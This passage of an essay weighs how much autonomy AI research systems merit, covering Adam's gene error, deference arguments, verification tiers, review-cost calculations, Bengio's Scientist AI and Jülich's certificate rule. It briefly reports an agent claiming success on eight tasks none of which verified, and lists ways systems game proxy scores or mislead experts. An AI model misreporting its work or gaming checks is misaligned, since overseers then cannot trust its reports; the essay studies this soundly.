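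This is good evidence that people miss things, but it does not show that a machine can search without bias. Kitano admits that scientific hypotheses, unlike positions in Go, may be infinite in number, that scientific descriptions are often inaccurate, and that experiments take time and money. He thinks researchers can manage these problems, for instance by starting with hypotheses about how molecules interact, but starting there is already a decision about where to look. Krenn and Champion worry that machines will have their own blind spots because of their design or badly chosen goals.

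A machine also has to recognise a discovery when it makes one. Kitano describes how an intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far too much of a chemical and produced a thin film, which led to the discovery of plastics that conduct electricity. A robot could easily try the same concentration, but if it measured only the yield of the intended product, it might record the film as a failure.

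Testing unlikely hypotheses can also produce more false discoveries than true ones. Suppose a machine tests 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true. Its test detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. It will confirm 80 true hypotheses and 495 false ones, so only about 14% of its apparent discoveries are real. If scientists had chosen hypotheses with a 20% chance of being true, about 80% of those confirmed by the same test would be true.

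More testing can solve much of this. If the machine repeats the test on everything it confirmed, and the errors are independent, it keeps 64 true hypotheses and about 25 false ones. A third round leaves about 51 true and one false. Robots are good at repetition, so the problem justifies controlling what a machine reports after one test, but not stopping it from testing strange ideas. However, repeating the test will not remove errors caused by a fault in the machine's assumptions.

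### Reliability without understanding

The detector designs raise the question of whether people can know something that nobody understands. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave a theory of justified belief in 1979 that suggests they can. On this theory, called reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A child who recognises her mother across a room knows who it is, although she has no idea how her visual system works. Applied to machines, the argument is:

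1. A true belief can be knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody understands the process.
2. Some machines are reliable on some kinds of question.
3. Therefore, people who accept a true result from such a machine can know it without understanding how the machine reached it.
4. Therefore, a person need not follow the reasoning before the result counts as knowledge.

Goldman did not write this as a case for autonomous science. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) cites his later work as an example of a stricter view of authority, which requires an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons. Lange also cites Durán and Jongsma, whose view is closer to the argument. They hold that trust in medical AI depends on reliable outputs and does not necessarily require transparency.

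Goldman's theory still requires somebody to believe the result. Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, dropped this requirement. Irzik (1995), in *Popper's epistemology and world three*, quotes Popper's distinction between subjective knowledge, which is a state of mind or a disposition to act, and objective knowledge, which "consists of problems, theories, and arguments as such". Popper placed objective knowledge in what he called the third world, separate from physical things and from minds. One of his examples was a book of logarithms that a computer calculates and prints, which would contain objective knowledge even if it sat in a library for years without a reader.

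By this standard, a laboratory that ran all night and stored its findings in a database would have produced knowledge before anyone arrived in the morning. But Popper's theory supports unlimited autonomy less than it first seems to. His third world includes false theories and bad arguments, so a claim can belong there without deserving acceptance. He also thought that science advances by criticism and that past success cannot show a theory to be true. *The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016) argues that he never reconciled knowledge that exists independently of people with the creative role of the person who criticises it. Another machine might fill that role, but someone would need a reason to think it was a good critic.

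Reliabilism has a similar gap. A machine's result may be knowledge even if nobody has checked that the machine is reliable, just as the child knows her mother without having had an eye test. But a hospital deciding whether to use the machine needs evidence of reliability, and somebody has to collect it by comparing the machine's answers with answers obtained in another way.

Adam's mistake shows why the comparison is important. It concluded that the gene YIL033C was responsible for glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine, and tests with 11 nutrients supported this. But the gene also helps regulate metabolism through another kind of protein, a kinase, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast did not include that kind of regulation, so it never considered the alternative. Sparkes and colleagues call the conclusion incorrect, though they note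 some evidence that the gene might do both jobs.

Adam's reliability is also hard to measure, because it depends on which questions one counts. Adam might do well on yeast enzymes in general and badly on genes that also regulate metabolism. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. It is a practical problem in research, because the most interesting question is often unlike the ones people used to test the machine.

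Krenn and Champion also think reliability isn't enough. They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle-physics experiment and the function of every protein. It would transform science, but scientists would still want to know how it reached its predictions. They propose building a "Teacher AI" to explain machine discoveries with diagrams, simpler examples and exercises. This is a reasonable answer to people who fear a loss of understanding, since it still calls for an explanation, but only after the machine has investigated. But no such teacher exists yet for the gravitational-wave detectors.

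### When the machine is the better judge

Someone might accept that people should look at a machine's results but question whether they should be allowed to change those results. Lange sets out an argument of this kind, which he calls AI preemptionism, and then rejects it. Earlier philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, defended the equivalent view about human experts.

1. The machine is more reliable than you are on this kind of question.
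2. If you weigh your own reasons against its answer, you will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, and more often than you do the reverse.
3. You want to be right as often as possible.
4. Therefore, you should let the machine's answer replace your own reasons.

Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a scientist is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases we would expect:

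| | Scientist right | Scientist wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 760 | 190 | 950 |
| Machine wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The scientist and the machine disagree in 230 cases, and the machine is right in 190 of them. The machine alone is 95% accurate. Accuracy falls to 80% if the scientist overrules it every time they disagree, and to 87.5% if a coin toss settles each disagreement.

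All this assumes that the scientist cannot tell which disagreements are the machine's fault. If she can, overruling may help. Let c be the share of the 40 correctable errors that she corrects, and m the share of the 190 correct answers that she wrongly overrules. The number of right answers is then:

950 + 40c − 190m

She improves on the machine only if c is more than 4.75 times m. If she corrects 30 of the 40 errors and wrongly overrules 19 correct answers, the total rises to 961. If she corrects 20 and wrongly overrules 38, the total falls to 932, even though she is much better than chance at spotting the machine's mistakes. Only experiments on human review can show how often real people improve on the machine.

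So the second premise is true of many people and false of some. But even a scientist who should never overrule the machine has a reason to keep her own opinion. When the two agree, the chance that the machine is right rises to almost 99%, and when they disagree it falls to 83%. The 230 disagreements contain 40 of the machine's 50 errors, so a laboratory could run another experiment on those cases and publish the others. It couldn't identify those cases if the scientist simply adopted the machine's answer.

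Lange's own objections concern what happens to people who defer. They may assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know, when it hasn't. The system shows no hesitation that might warn them, and a doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons at all. He would treat the machine's answer as one strong reason among others. People would defer to it by default, but they would hold back or reconsider if:

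- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the machine;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a person or another AI system of similar reliability disagrees;
- they have evidence that the machine plausibly did not consider.

In an ordinary case, this gives the same answer as preemptionism. The last exception also needs care, because a confident person can nearly always think of something the machine might have overlooked. Someone who used the exception freely would soon be overruling correct answers again.

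The exception for unfamiliar questions is much stronger. A machine that is right 95% of the time overall might be right on 99% of 900 familiar questions but only 59% of 100 new ones. If the scientist is right 80% of the time on both kinds, she should follow the machine on the familiar questions and her own judgment on the new ones, which would give 971 correct answers out of 1,000. Always deferring to the machine would give 950. But it is hard to know which questions are new in the relevant way, and with YIL033C there was no warning in either Adam's model or its test results.

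### What accuracy does not settle

According to the cichicago newsletter, people's priorities decide which problems are important. This would hold even for a machine that was always right. Suppose such a machine correctly predicted that one research programme would cure a fatal disease affecting 500 children a year, and that another would relieve mild pain for ten million adults. People who accepted both predictions could still disagree about which programme to fund without either side being wrong about the facts.

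King, Rowland and colleagues (2009), in *The Robot Scientist Adam*, expected robot scientists to be simpler to develop than general AI because they had no essential need to take account of "the social milieu". That was plausible for Adam because people had already chosen its question, but it is much less plausible for a machine that chooses which disease to study or decides whether to use a limited supply of tissue.

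Kitano's plan to explore without judging importance still requires somebody to decide that a broad search deserves money that could have paid for work on a known disease. He himself expects the high cost of these systems to push their owners towards questions that reflect their own interests. He regrets this because the owners may cut off the apparently worthless searches that he values most.

He also doubts that a system could ever be completely autonomous, because its owner's intentions would influence it even in free-run mode. *AI Can't Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, questions whether this kind of influence rules out autonomy. If a physicist fills a child's life with physics and the child becomes a physicist, we don't usually conclude that the child lacks autonomy. Similarly, the public funds science through taxes, yet scientists propose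 their own problems.

The public has long paid for research whose details it did not choose, which is a good reason to let machines choose questions too. But the public can move the money elsewhere through its representatives. A machine that investigated without limits would have to control its own budget as well as its questions, and neither Kitano nor Krenn and Champion propose that.

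## Graded autonomy: matching freedom to how well results can be checked

Graded autonomy gives a machine more freedom in some kinds of research than in others. Zenil, Tegnér and 18 colleagues, including King and Kitano, argue for it in *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* (2026). They want systems that complete the research cycle at machine speed but serve human priorities and produce results people can verify.

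They see risks at both extremes. Full automation could produce results that nobody needs or can interpret, while requiring a person at every step could confine research to ideas that people already find natural. They also worry that science could narrow if machines kept reusing each other's results uncritically, much as a language model gets worse when it is trained repeatedly on its own output.

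In one proposed arrangement, people would run the large cycle of a scientific field, deciding what is worth asking and what counts as background knowledge. Machines would run the small cycles of forming and testing hypotheses within it. People could step in at checkpoints to reinterpret a result or add an ethical limit.

### The cost of working together

To decide where people should step in, Zenil and colleagues compare how long a research cycle takes with and without them. If T(H) is the human time, T(M) the machine time and C the time spent on coordination, such as explaining and interpreting results, a team needs:

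T(H+M) = T(H) + T(M) + C

The team saves time if this total is less than the time a person or a machine would need alone. The equation allows this if T(H) and T(M) mean the time each partner spends on a share of the job. If they mean the time each would need alone, as the equation literally says, the total is always larger than either. Suppose a chemist alone needs 100 hours and a machine alone needs 20. If the chemist spends 4 hours ruling out hopeless compounds, the machine might need only 10. The team would then take 17 hours with 3 hours of coordination, which is faster than the machine alone, but 22 hours with 8 hours of coordination, which is slower.

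Zenil and colleagues expect C to be close to zero in materials design and very large in medicine and the social sciences. They conclude that materials science and molecular biology, where experiments give quick feedback, may suit almost total automation, while people should stay in charge in medicine and social science. They admit that nobody has measured this well enough to be sure.

However, the conclusion doesn't follow from the equation. If people slow medical research the most, speed would be a reason to remove them from medicine first. Zenil and colleagues want to keep them there because medical results need interpretation and the risks are higher. So their recommendation must depend mainly on how easily people can check a result and on what happens if it is wrong.

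### The strength of the check

The main principle of *Autonomous Research Agents*, the August 2026 survey, is that a system's autonomy should depend on the strength of the available verification signal. A verification signal is evidence, independent of the system's own claims, that a result is right or wrong. The survey ranks these signals in eight tiers, according to whether passing the check guarantees that the claim is true and how easily a system could pass without being right.

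| Tier | Check | How a bad claim can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof assistant | The formal statement doesn't say what the author meant |
| 2 | Running code against tests or unseen data | The right numbers come from a wrong explanation |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulation | The instruments can't detect the relevant difference |
| 4 | Tracing a claim to its sources | The source is real but doesn't support the conclusion |
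| 5 | A score from a trained model, or another stand-in for success | The system learns to raise the score without doing the work |
| 6 | Judgment of a human expert | The system misleads the expert |
| 7 | Agreement between AI agents, or activity logs | The agents share a mistake |
| 8 | The model's own opinion | The model prefers its own work |

Human judgment ranks sixth because the checks are ordered by how hard they are to fool, and people can be persuaded to accept a bad step that a proof assistant would reject. But the higher-ranked checks cover fewer claims. A proof assistant can't be used to decide whether a disease is worth studying, for example.

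How well a person can check an AI's work also depends on what they can see. The survey describes an experiment by Wang and Wang (2026) in which people gave feedback to an AI coding agent after seeing only its programs' output. The agent did not fully complete any task. When the feedback also drew on the code, the agent began to reach working solutions again. A scientist who approves a finished manuscript without seeing the analysis is in much the same position as the people who saw only the output.

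The bottom of the table looks as weak as its position suggests. In a test by Chen (2025), which the survey also cites, a research agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but verification confirmed none of these successes. With compulsory checks built into the system, its claims matched its results.

The tiers apply to claims, so one system can produce claims in several tiers. If a robot measures the growth of diseased cells with and without compound X, the measurement is in tier 3. If it then writes, without testing this, that compound X works by blocking a certain protein, the explanation is in tier 8. According to the survey, readers may trust the explanation because the measurement was sound. Under a careful grading scheme, the robot could record the measurement by itself but would have to hold back the explanation.

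Grading autonomy by claim also helps with a disagreement about fields. Zenil and colleagues consider molecular biology suitable for almost total automation, but *AutoResearch AI* lists laboratory biology and chemistry, along with medicine and the social sciences, among the fields where slow physical experiments and mixed evidence limit autonomy. They can both be right, about different biological claims. A robot can find out in days whether a yeast strain grows without a certain gene, but finding out whether a gene causes a human disease may take years and can't be done with a single instrument.

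To use a verification signal, people need to see what the system did and judge whether it was right. Logs and live monitoring help them see what it did. Judging it becomes difficult when the system knows more than its overseers, and researchers are trying methods such as having two copies of a model argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that monitoring misses whatever nobody thought to record, while a debate can produce a confident wrong verdict. A highly autonomous system needs both monitoring and a way to judge its results, so the survey would increase its freedom only to the point where both still work.

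### What an organisation will answer for

In the ExxonMobil framework, Zheng and colleagues hold that an agent should never have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to take responsibility for. Reviewers start from the highest autonomy level the system's capability rating allows, ask whether the risk is acceptable, and lower the level if it isn't. If the risk is still too high at A1, where a person starts every task, the developers have to redesign the system.

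The organisation has to answer for bad advice at A2, for a wrong action at A3, often for badly written goals or limits at A4, and for the policy used to hand over authority at A5. Zheng and colleagues applied the scheme to a data-engineering agent in their own company. The agent had a high capability rating but received a lower level of permission.

But an organisation's willingness to accept accountability isn't evidence that its system is reliable. A company might accept a great deal of risk because the harm would fall on other people, or because it doubts that anyone would trace an error back to it. Willingness works better as a second limit on autonomy, alongside the checks. If the checks on a drug-screening system justify A4 but the hospital will answer only for A3, the system gets A3. If the checks justify only A2, the system gets A2 even if the hospital would accept A4.

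*AutoResearch AI* uses a scale from L0 to L4 to describe the order in which people might hand research over to AI. The AI does much of the research at L2, but it takes over routine verification and most decisions about which lines of research to continue or drop only at L3. People keep final accountability even at L4. The survey describes these levels without claiming that higher ones are better.

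Any scheme that ties permissions to autonomy levels also needs reviewers to agree on each system's level. When a second reader classified the systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*, the two readers agreed less about how autonomous each system was than about which materials its team had released. A rule such as "the agent may not order new chemicals" may be easier to apply than "the agent may operate at L3".

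### When a human review is worth its cost

None of these schemes says exactly when a person should review a result. A simple rule can illustrate the choice. Review pays when:

e × c × H > R

Here e is the chance that the result is wrong, c is the chance that the review catches the error, H is the harm if the error stands, and R is the cost of the review, including delay. All the numbers below are invented, and H and R are in dollars so they can be compared.

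| Result and review | e | c | H | e × c × H | R | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked lemma: reread the proof | 0.001% | 50% | $20,000 | $0.10 | $2,000 | No |
| Machine-checked lemma: read the formal statement | 2% | 90% | $20,000 | $360 | $100 | Yes |
| Re-analysis of data, to choose the next analysis | 10% | 60% | $10,000 | $600 | $1,500 | No |
| Re-analysis of data, to justify a new study | 10% | 60% | $400,000 | $24,000 | $1,500 | Yes |
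| Dose of a drug for a patient | 1% | 70% | $1,000,000 | $7,000 | $200 | Yes |

Once a proof assistant has accepted the proof of a theorem, a mathematician who rereads every step is almost certainly wasting time. It is still worth spending an hour to check that the formal statement of the theorem matches the intended one, because the program can't check that.

The two re-analyses differ only in how their results are used. At these values of e and c, a review is worth its cost if a mistake would cost more than $25,000. A laboratory could therefore let its machine re-analyse old data overnight and call in a statistician only when someone wants to spend a large sum based on the result.

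The dose needs a review even if the machine is very good, because a review costs little compared with the harm a wrong dose could do. Reviews cost more than they save only when fewer than about one dose in 3,500 is wrong. In an emergency, if waiting for a pharmacist would itself do $20,000 worth of expected harm to the patient, the doctor should give the dose and have it checked afterwards.

Drug companies seem to be settling on a fixed rule for something similar. In R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, says that someone has to review a language model's output before it goes to a regulatory agency, and that companies use the models for drafts, not final reports. This rule will sometimes require a pointless review, but companies can apply it without estimating e.

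By the same calculation, better automatic checks justify more freedom. Suppose a program reruns each analysis on unseen data, catches 80% of the errors and never rejects a correct result. Among the analyses that pass, the error rate falls from 10% to about 2.2%. If a statistician would still catch 60% of the remaining errors, a review is now worth paying for only when a mistake would cost more than about $115,000. In practice, the statistician may catch fewer because the remaining errors may be the difficult ones.

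### Where the calculation breaks down

The error rate e is often unknown. Checking a sample of results gives an estimate, but the sample must be very large if errors are rare. If n checked results contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that e is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one dose in 3,500 is wrong, a hospital would need about 10,500 correct doses in a row. Even then, the evidence would apply only to similar patients and drugs.

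Asking a model how sure it is may not help much. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites work by Phillips and colleagues (2026) showing that models often fail to decline to answer when they are most uncertain. A hospital that relied on a model to flag the doses it was unsure about could miss the ones that most needed attention.

The reviewer may also be more likely to make a mistake when the machine does. Zenil and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from 82% to 45.5% when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions. Similarly, a pharmacist who normally catches 70% of dosing errors might catch only 20% after seeing the machine's answer. The review would then be worth $2,000 instead of $7,000. That is still more than this review costs, but a more expensive one might not be worth doing. One remedy is to ask the pharmacist to write down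 a dose before seeing the machine's.

Adding a second program to check results helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Two programs that each catch 70% of errors will together catch 91% if their misses are independent, but still only 70% if they miss the same errors.

Errors can also be correlated across patients. If the machine uses one faulty formula for 10,000 people, all of them may get the wrong dose before anyone notices the first injury. Reviewing the formula is worth far more than reviewing a single dose because it protects everyone.

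The hardest cases involve irreversible harm. The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000 as equal to a certain loss of $10,000. That is reasonable for a laboratory budget, where savings in one project can cover a loss in another. It is much less reasonable for deaths, and it is no use for deciding on an experiment that might release a dangerous virus, because neither e nor H has a credible value. A fixed requirement makes more sense in such cases. Zheng and colleagues propose requiring an agent at A3 to get approval for any action that people can't reverse or contain, whatever its expected benefit.

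Reviewers also make mistakes, as in the earlier comparison between a scientist and a more accurate machine. If a pharmacist sometimes changes a correct dose to a wrong one, that harm also counts against review.

### Knowing without acting

The schemes so far limit what a machine may do, but the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would rather build one without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system becomes a dangerous agent only if it combines intelligence, ways of affecting the world and goals. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have intelligence but no goals, and would affect the world only by answering questions.

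It would have two parts. The first, a world model, proposes cause-and-effect theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. The second, an inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true. Suppose the data on compound X fit two theories. On the first, which has a probability of 75%, X blocks a protein that drives the disease, and there is a 90% chance that it will help patients. On the second, contaminated samples caused the result, and the chance is only 10%. The system would combine them:

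0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

The system would report a 70% chance that X helps, and a user could ask it to explain each part of the estimate. It would also treat a published claim as evidence about both the world and the person who wrote it. Even if an article says X works, X might not work, and the authors might have had a reason to exaggerate.

Bengio and colleagues think this design would leave little room for manipulation. Given the data and the starting assumptions, each question has one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Real training would only approximate this, though they expect more computing power to improve the approximation. They also consider predictions that can change the outcome, such as an election forecast that discourages voters. To avoid this, users could ask what would happen in an imagined world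 where the system doesn't exist.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can generate hypotheses and design good experiments without human-like agency, because its predictions can be turned into experimental designs. They are responding to the objection that science requires choosing experiments, and that choosing an experiment in order to learn something looks like pursuing a goal.

Bayesian experimental design, a standard method that Zenil and colleagues also recommend, shows how this could work. Suppose two theories are equally likely. Test A has a 90% chance of a positive result if the first is right and a 10% chance if the second is. For test B, the chances are 55% and 45%. On average, test A would provide about 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right, compared with less than 0.01 for test B. The system can calculate this without preferring either result or wanting to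 run either test, and a person can then decide which one to run.

This is a good answer for designing a single experiment, but a weaker one for a closed loop. If another program automatically runs the best test, feeds the result back and requests the next one, the two programs together pursue a goal even if the Scientist AI alone doesn't. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could create a similar danger by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some aim and then carrying out the answers.

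Bengio and colleagues propose using a Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action or answer causes harm, and block it if the probability is above a limit that people set. They also say that technical means alone can't remove the risk, and they call for laws and treaties. So a laboratory would still have to choose between having a person approve every test, which would be very slow for a robot like Adam that can start 1,000 a day, and accepting an agent with a guardrail. The second option is easier to defend when the agent is narrow, because a robot that can only grow yeast has few ways to do damage, although Bengio and colleagues do not think that narrowness removes the risk entirely.

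The system can also compare only the theories it has found. Bengio and colleagues concede that no search can guarantee finding every good theory, and suggest including all existing human theories so that the system at least doesn't miss those. This might have helped Adam with the gene YIL033C, since biologists already knew about the kind of regulation that Adam's model left out. It would not help with an explanation nobody has proposed.

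### What scientists would delegate

Ai2, which develops AI models and research tools, published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* in November 2026. The paper describes interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. They were most interested in handing over slow, repetitive work: processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and doing administration. Some hoped to spend the time saved on fieldwork or mentoring.

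They disagreed about much of the rest. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that one biologist would not use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was open to automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but had doubts about giving AI a colleague's unpublished paper to review. Ai2 calls the study exploratory and doesn't claim that its 17 participants represent scientific opinion.

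Several of those interviewed check AI answers against the original publications because they worry that tools will state mistakes confidently or find only the studies that support a favoured idea. They also want to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and which files it opened. Ai2 suggests turning these concerns into tests, for example by measuring whether an agent reviewing the literature misses contradictory evidence. It has not yet developed those tests with scientists.

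A calculation based on error and harm leaves out some concerns. An agent could analyse patient interviews perfectly and still violate the patients' privacy by opening a file it had no permission to see. One early-career biologist limited their use of AI to learn skills they hoped to teach later. Doing the work has a value for that biologist that it might not have for an experienced colleague, so the two could reasonably give the same AI system different amounts of freedom.

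Scientists' use of chatbots offers a rough comparison. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. All three authors work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the system to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. That fits the idea of matching scrutiny to difficulty, but it doesn't show how much they verified. Scientists may compare an answer with the original paper without leaving any trace in the chat, and those who ask the chatbot to check its own work are relying on the weakest signal in the table.

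## Conditions on what a machine may assert

A laboratory could let a machine study a compound without supervision and still restrict what the machine tells anyone about it. Machines could be allowed to assert claims under certain conditions, as a middle course between letting only people publish claims and letting machines publish anything. The conditions might concern how confident the machine is, what evidence it can show, or both. Many of them come from philosophers' accounts of assertion between people, so it helps to ask first whether a language model asserts anything.

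### Whether a language model asserts anything

A chatbot might produce sentences without asserting them, as a person does when reading out "compound X slows disease Y" to test a microphone. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives three reasons to take seriously the view that chatbots do make assertions. First, developers train chatbots to be informative, so informing people is arguably the purpose of their answers. Second, chatbots also produce questions, warnings and fiction, and users treat a false sentence in a story differently from a false answer to a medical question. Third, when a user challenges a claim, a chatbot will often defend, explain or withdraw it, much as a person would.

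The objections are that asserting requires things a chatbot may lack, such as understanding its own sentences, having beliefs and intentions, and keeping track of what its listener believes. Williams and Bayne also discuss Butlin and Viebahn's argument that only a speaker who can be sanctioned for breaking the rules of assertion can assert. Users can keep track of a chatbot's credibility, and training on human ratings may make the chatbot sensitive to users' credibility. But to count as a sanction, losing credibility must also be bad for the speaker, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests that a bad reputation could harm.

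Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from the ethics of conversation:

1. A cooperative speaker takes the listener's goals properly into account and acts on them, which is a kind of respect.
2. Anyone who benefits from this respect in a shared project owes it in return.
3. We do not owe it to present-day language models, so they do not have it for us.
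4. Assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge through cooperation of this kind.
5. Therefore, present-day language models cannot assert.

Someone who thinks we do owe language models some respect could reject the third step. Almotahari also considers the reply that a model does something close enough to assertion. When an airport loudspeaker announces a gate, passengers seem to learn the gate in the same way whether a person or a computer produced the announcement. He answers that if the computer's announcement doesn't depend on cooperation, it passes on knowledge in a different way from human assertion. He may be right, but a wrong announcement from either source can make a passenger miss the plane.

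Another possibility is that the model speaks as a proxy. Nickel, whose account Williams and Bayne describe, compares it to a child whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's. This works well if a hospital approves a leaflet on compound X and has a chatbot read it out. It works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody at the company has seen the answer, let alone decided to assert it. And if the chatbot has real freedom to interpret the company's views, it seems to be making assertions of its own about what the company thinks, which brings back the original objections. (Who should answer for such claims is a separate problem.)

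Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a bank whose AI system gives a customer a credit score of 550. It is natural to say that the system tells the bank her score is low. According to Williams and Bayne, Cappelen and Dever suspect that theories which deny this are too closely modelled on people. Williams and Bayne reply that nobody has yet produced a better one. They prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters", like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. The toddler has some of the abilities that assertion requires, but only partly.

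This description seems sensible, but a rule for machines need not depend on philosophers agreeing on it. Patients may act on a chatbot's answer whether or not it is an assertion in the full sense, so the rule can apply to any output that presents a claim as settled.

### Truth, warrant and knowledge

Philosophers also disagree about when a person may assert something. On the truth norm, the claim has to be true. On the warrant norm, the speaker needs good grounds for it, and on the knowledge norm, which Timothy Williamson defends, the speaker has to know it. These norms give different verdicts on a machine that asserts that compound X works:

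| Situation | Truth norm | Warrant norm | Knowledge norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine guesses and happens to be right | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Careful tests favour X because of a hidden fault, and X does nothing | Not allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| The same faulty tests favour X, and X happens to work | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Sound tests favour X, and X works | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

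The robot Adam was arguably in the second situation with the gene YIL033C, and nothing in its data revealed the mistake. The truth and knowledge norms are therefore useful for judging a claim afterwards, but a designer cannot build a machine that simply obeys them. A designer can build one that looks for good grounds, but someone has to decide how good those grounds must be.

On another view, asserting a claim commits the speaker to defending it against reasonable challenges and retracting it if it turns out to be unsupported. A chatbot can do this within a conversation. But if it tells 5,000 patients that compound X works, then retracts the claim when one of them challenges it, the other 4,999 still have the old answer. A machine that makes claims to many people therefore needs a way to send them corrections.

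### Whether a model can test its own claims

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that language models have no internal means of testing, withdrawing or defending a claim. A model produces true and false sentences by the same process, generating text according to which words are likely to come next. If it writes "I'm not sure", it produces those words in the same way, with no internal signal of doubt behind them. On this view, the problem remains even when every answer is correct, because users receive a conclusion without seeing any evaluation of the evidence.

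The claim about doubt is probably too strong. Williams and Bayne cite Marks and Tegmark (2024), who found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they altered this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. This is evidence that models can represent the difference between true and false, though it falls far short of a procedure for checking claims.

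The objection applies less well when the model is part of a larger system. Suppose a model writes proofs and sends them to a proof assistant such as Lean, and the system can release only the proofs that Lean accepts. The system then tests claims and discards the ones that fail, even though the testing happens outside the language model. A coding agent that must run its program before reporting success is similar.

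Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider systems with search, tools and external memory, and conclude that these additions make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". This criticism is fair for a chatbot that adds links to an answer without checking that the linked pages support it. It is much less persuasive when a failed check stops the system from making the claim.

Still, a check covers only the claims that go through it, so for each claim one has to ask whether a tool could have stopped it.

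### Jülich's certificates

*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for machines that speak to the public about high-stakes matters, such as health, liberty and politics. A machine may flatly assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate, a record of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined".

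Jülich takes the demand for visible grounds from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought that a person may assert that a certain kind of number exists only after finding a way to construct one. Nobody knows, for example, whether the digit 7 appears infinitely often in pi. Most mathematicians would still assert that it either does or doesn't, but Brouwer would not, because nobody has proved either possibility. Jülich leaves aside Brouwer's theory of truth.

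A good track record would not satisfy Jülich. A citizen who knows that a chatbot is right 95% of the time still has no grounds to examine or dispute for a particular answer. People also make claims without showing their evidence, but a journalist, for example, can usually be identified and held to account later. There may be no such person behind a machine's claim, so Jülich wants its grounds to be available from the start.

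The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. An institution declares which questions the machine covers, what standard a claim must meet, and how much time and computing power the machine may use.
2. The machine looks for certificates on both sides. Each identifies the claim, the evidence and its origin, the assumptions and the date.
3. A certificate counts only if an auditor can check it, it applies to this particular case, and people have a way to challenge it. A genuine report on a different oil lease would not count.
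4. The machine asserts the claim if certificates establish it and none establishes the opposite. It denies the claim if the reverse holds. If neither side has such a certificate, or both do, the answer is Undetermined.
5. The machine gives the reason for an Undetermined answer, such as missing evidence, a measurement that is too imprecise, or conflicting findings.

A machine needs separate justification to assert that a claim is false. If it finds no good evidence that compound X works, it may not conclude from this that X doesn't work.

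Jülich illustrates the rule with an invented scandal. A cabinet secretary has leased public oil reserves on what look like generous terms, and oil executives are rumoured to have given him money. Citizens ask a chatbot whether he engaged in serious corruption. Under the declared standard, this accusation has six parts, including that the benefit was worth at least $500,000.

| What the standard requires | At first | After a congressional report |
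|---|---|---|
| He held the office | Established | Established |
| He awarded the leases | Established | Established |
| He received the benefit | Records incomplete | Established by subpoenaed records |
| The lease terms were below market value | No adequate valuation | Established by a valuation |
| The benefit was worth at least $500,000 | Between $300,000 and $800,000, so open | Between $760,000 and $840,000, so established |
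| He gave the favourable terms in exchange for it | No official finding | Established by the committee's finding |
| **Answer** | **Undetermined** | **Assert** |

The midpoint of the first valuation is $550,000, so a program that used only its best estimate would have concluded that the benefit was large enough. Jülich's machine cannot conclude this, because the true value might be $300,000. After the report, even the lowest possible value is above the threshold.

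A citizen who accepts all the evidence can still ask who chose the $500,000 threshold and why. The choice matters because the second valuation would not have settled the matter if the threshold had been $800,000. The machine should apply and display the threshold, but the institution that set it must defend it.

Clearing the secretary would be harder than accusing him. Evidence that one payment was innocent does not rule out another, so the general accusation could remain Undetermined for years, and people might take that as a sign of guilt. Jülich suggests also asking about specific allegations, each naming one act and one payment. If the named payment turned out to be worth at most $400,000, the machine could deny that allegation while the general one remained open.

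### Why the third answer is hard to avoid

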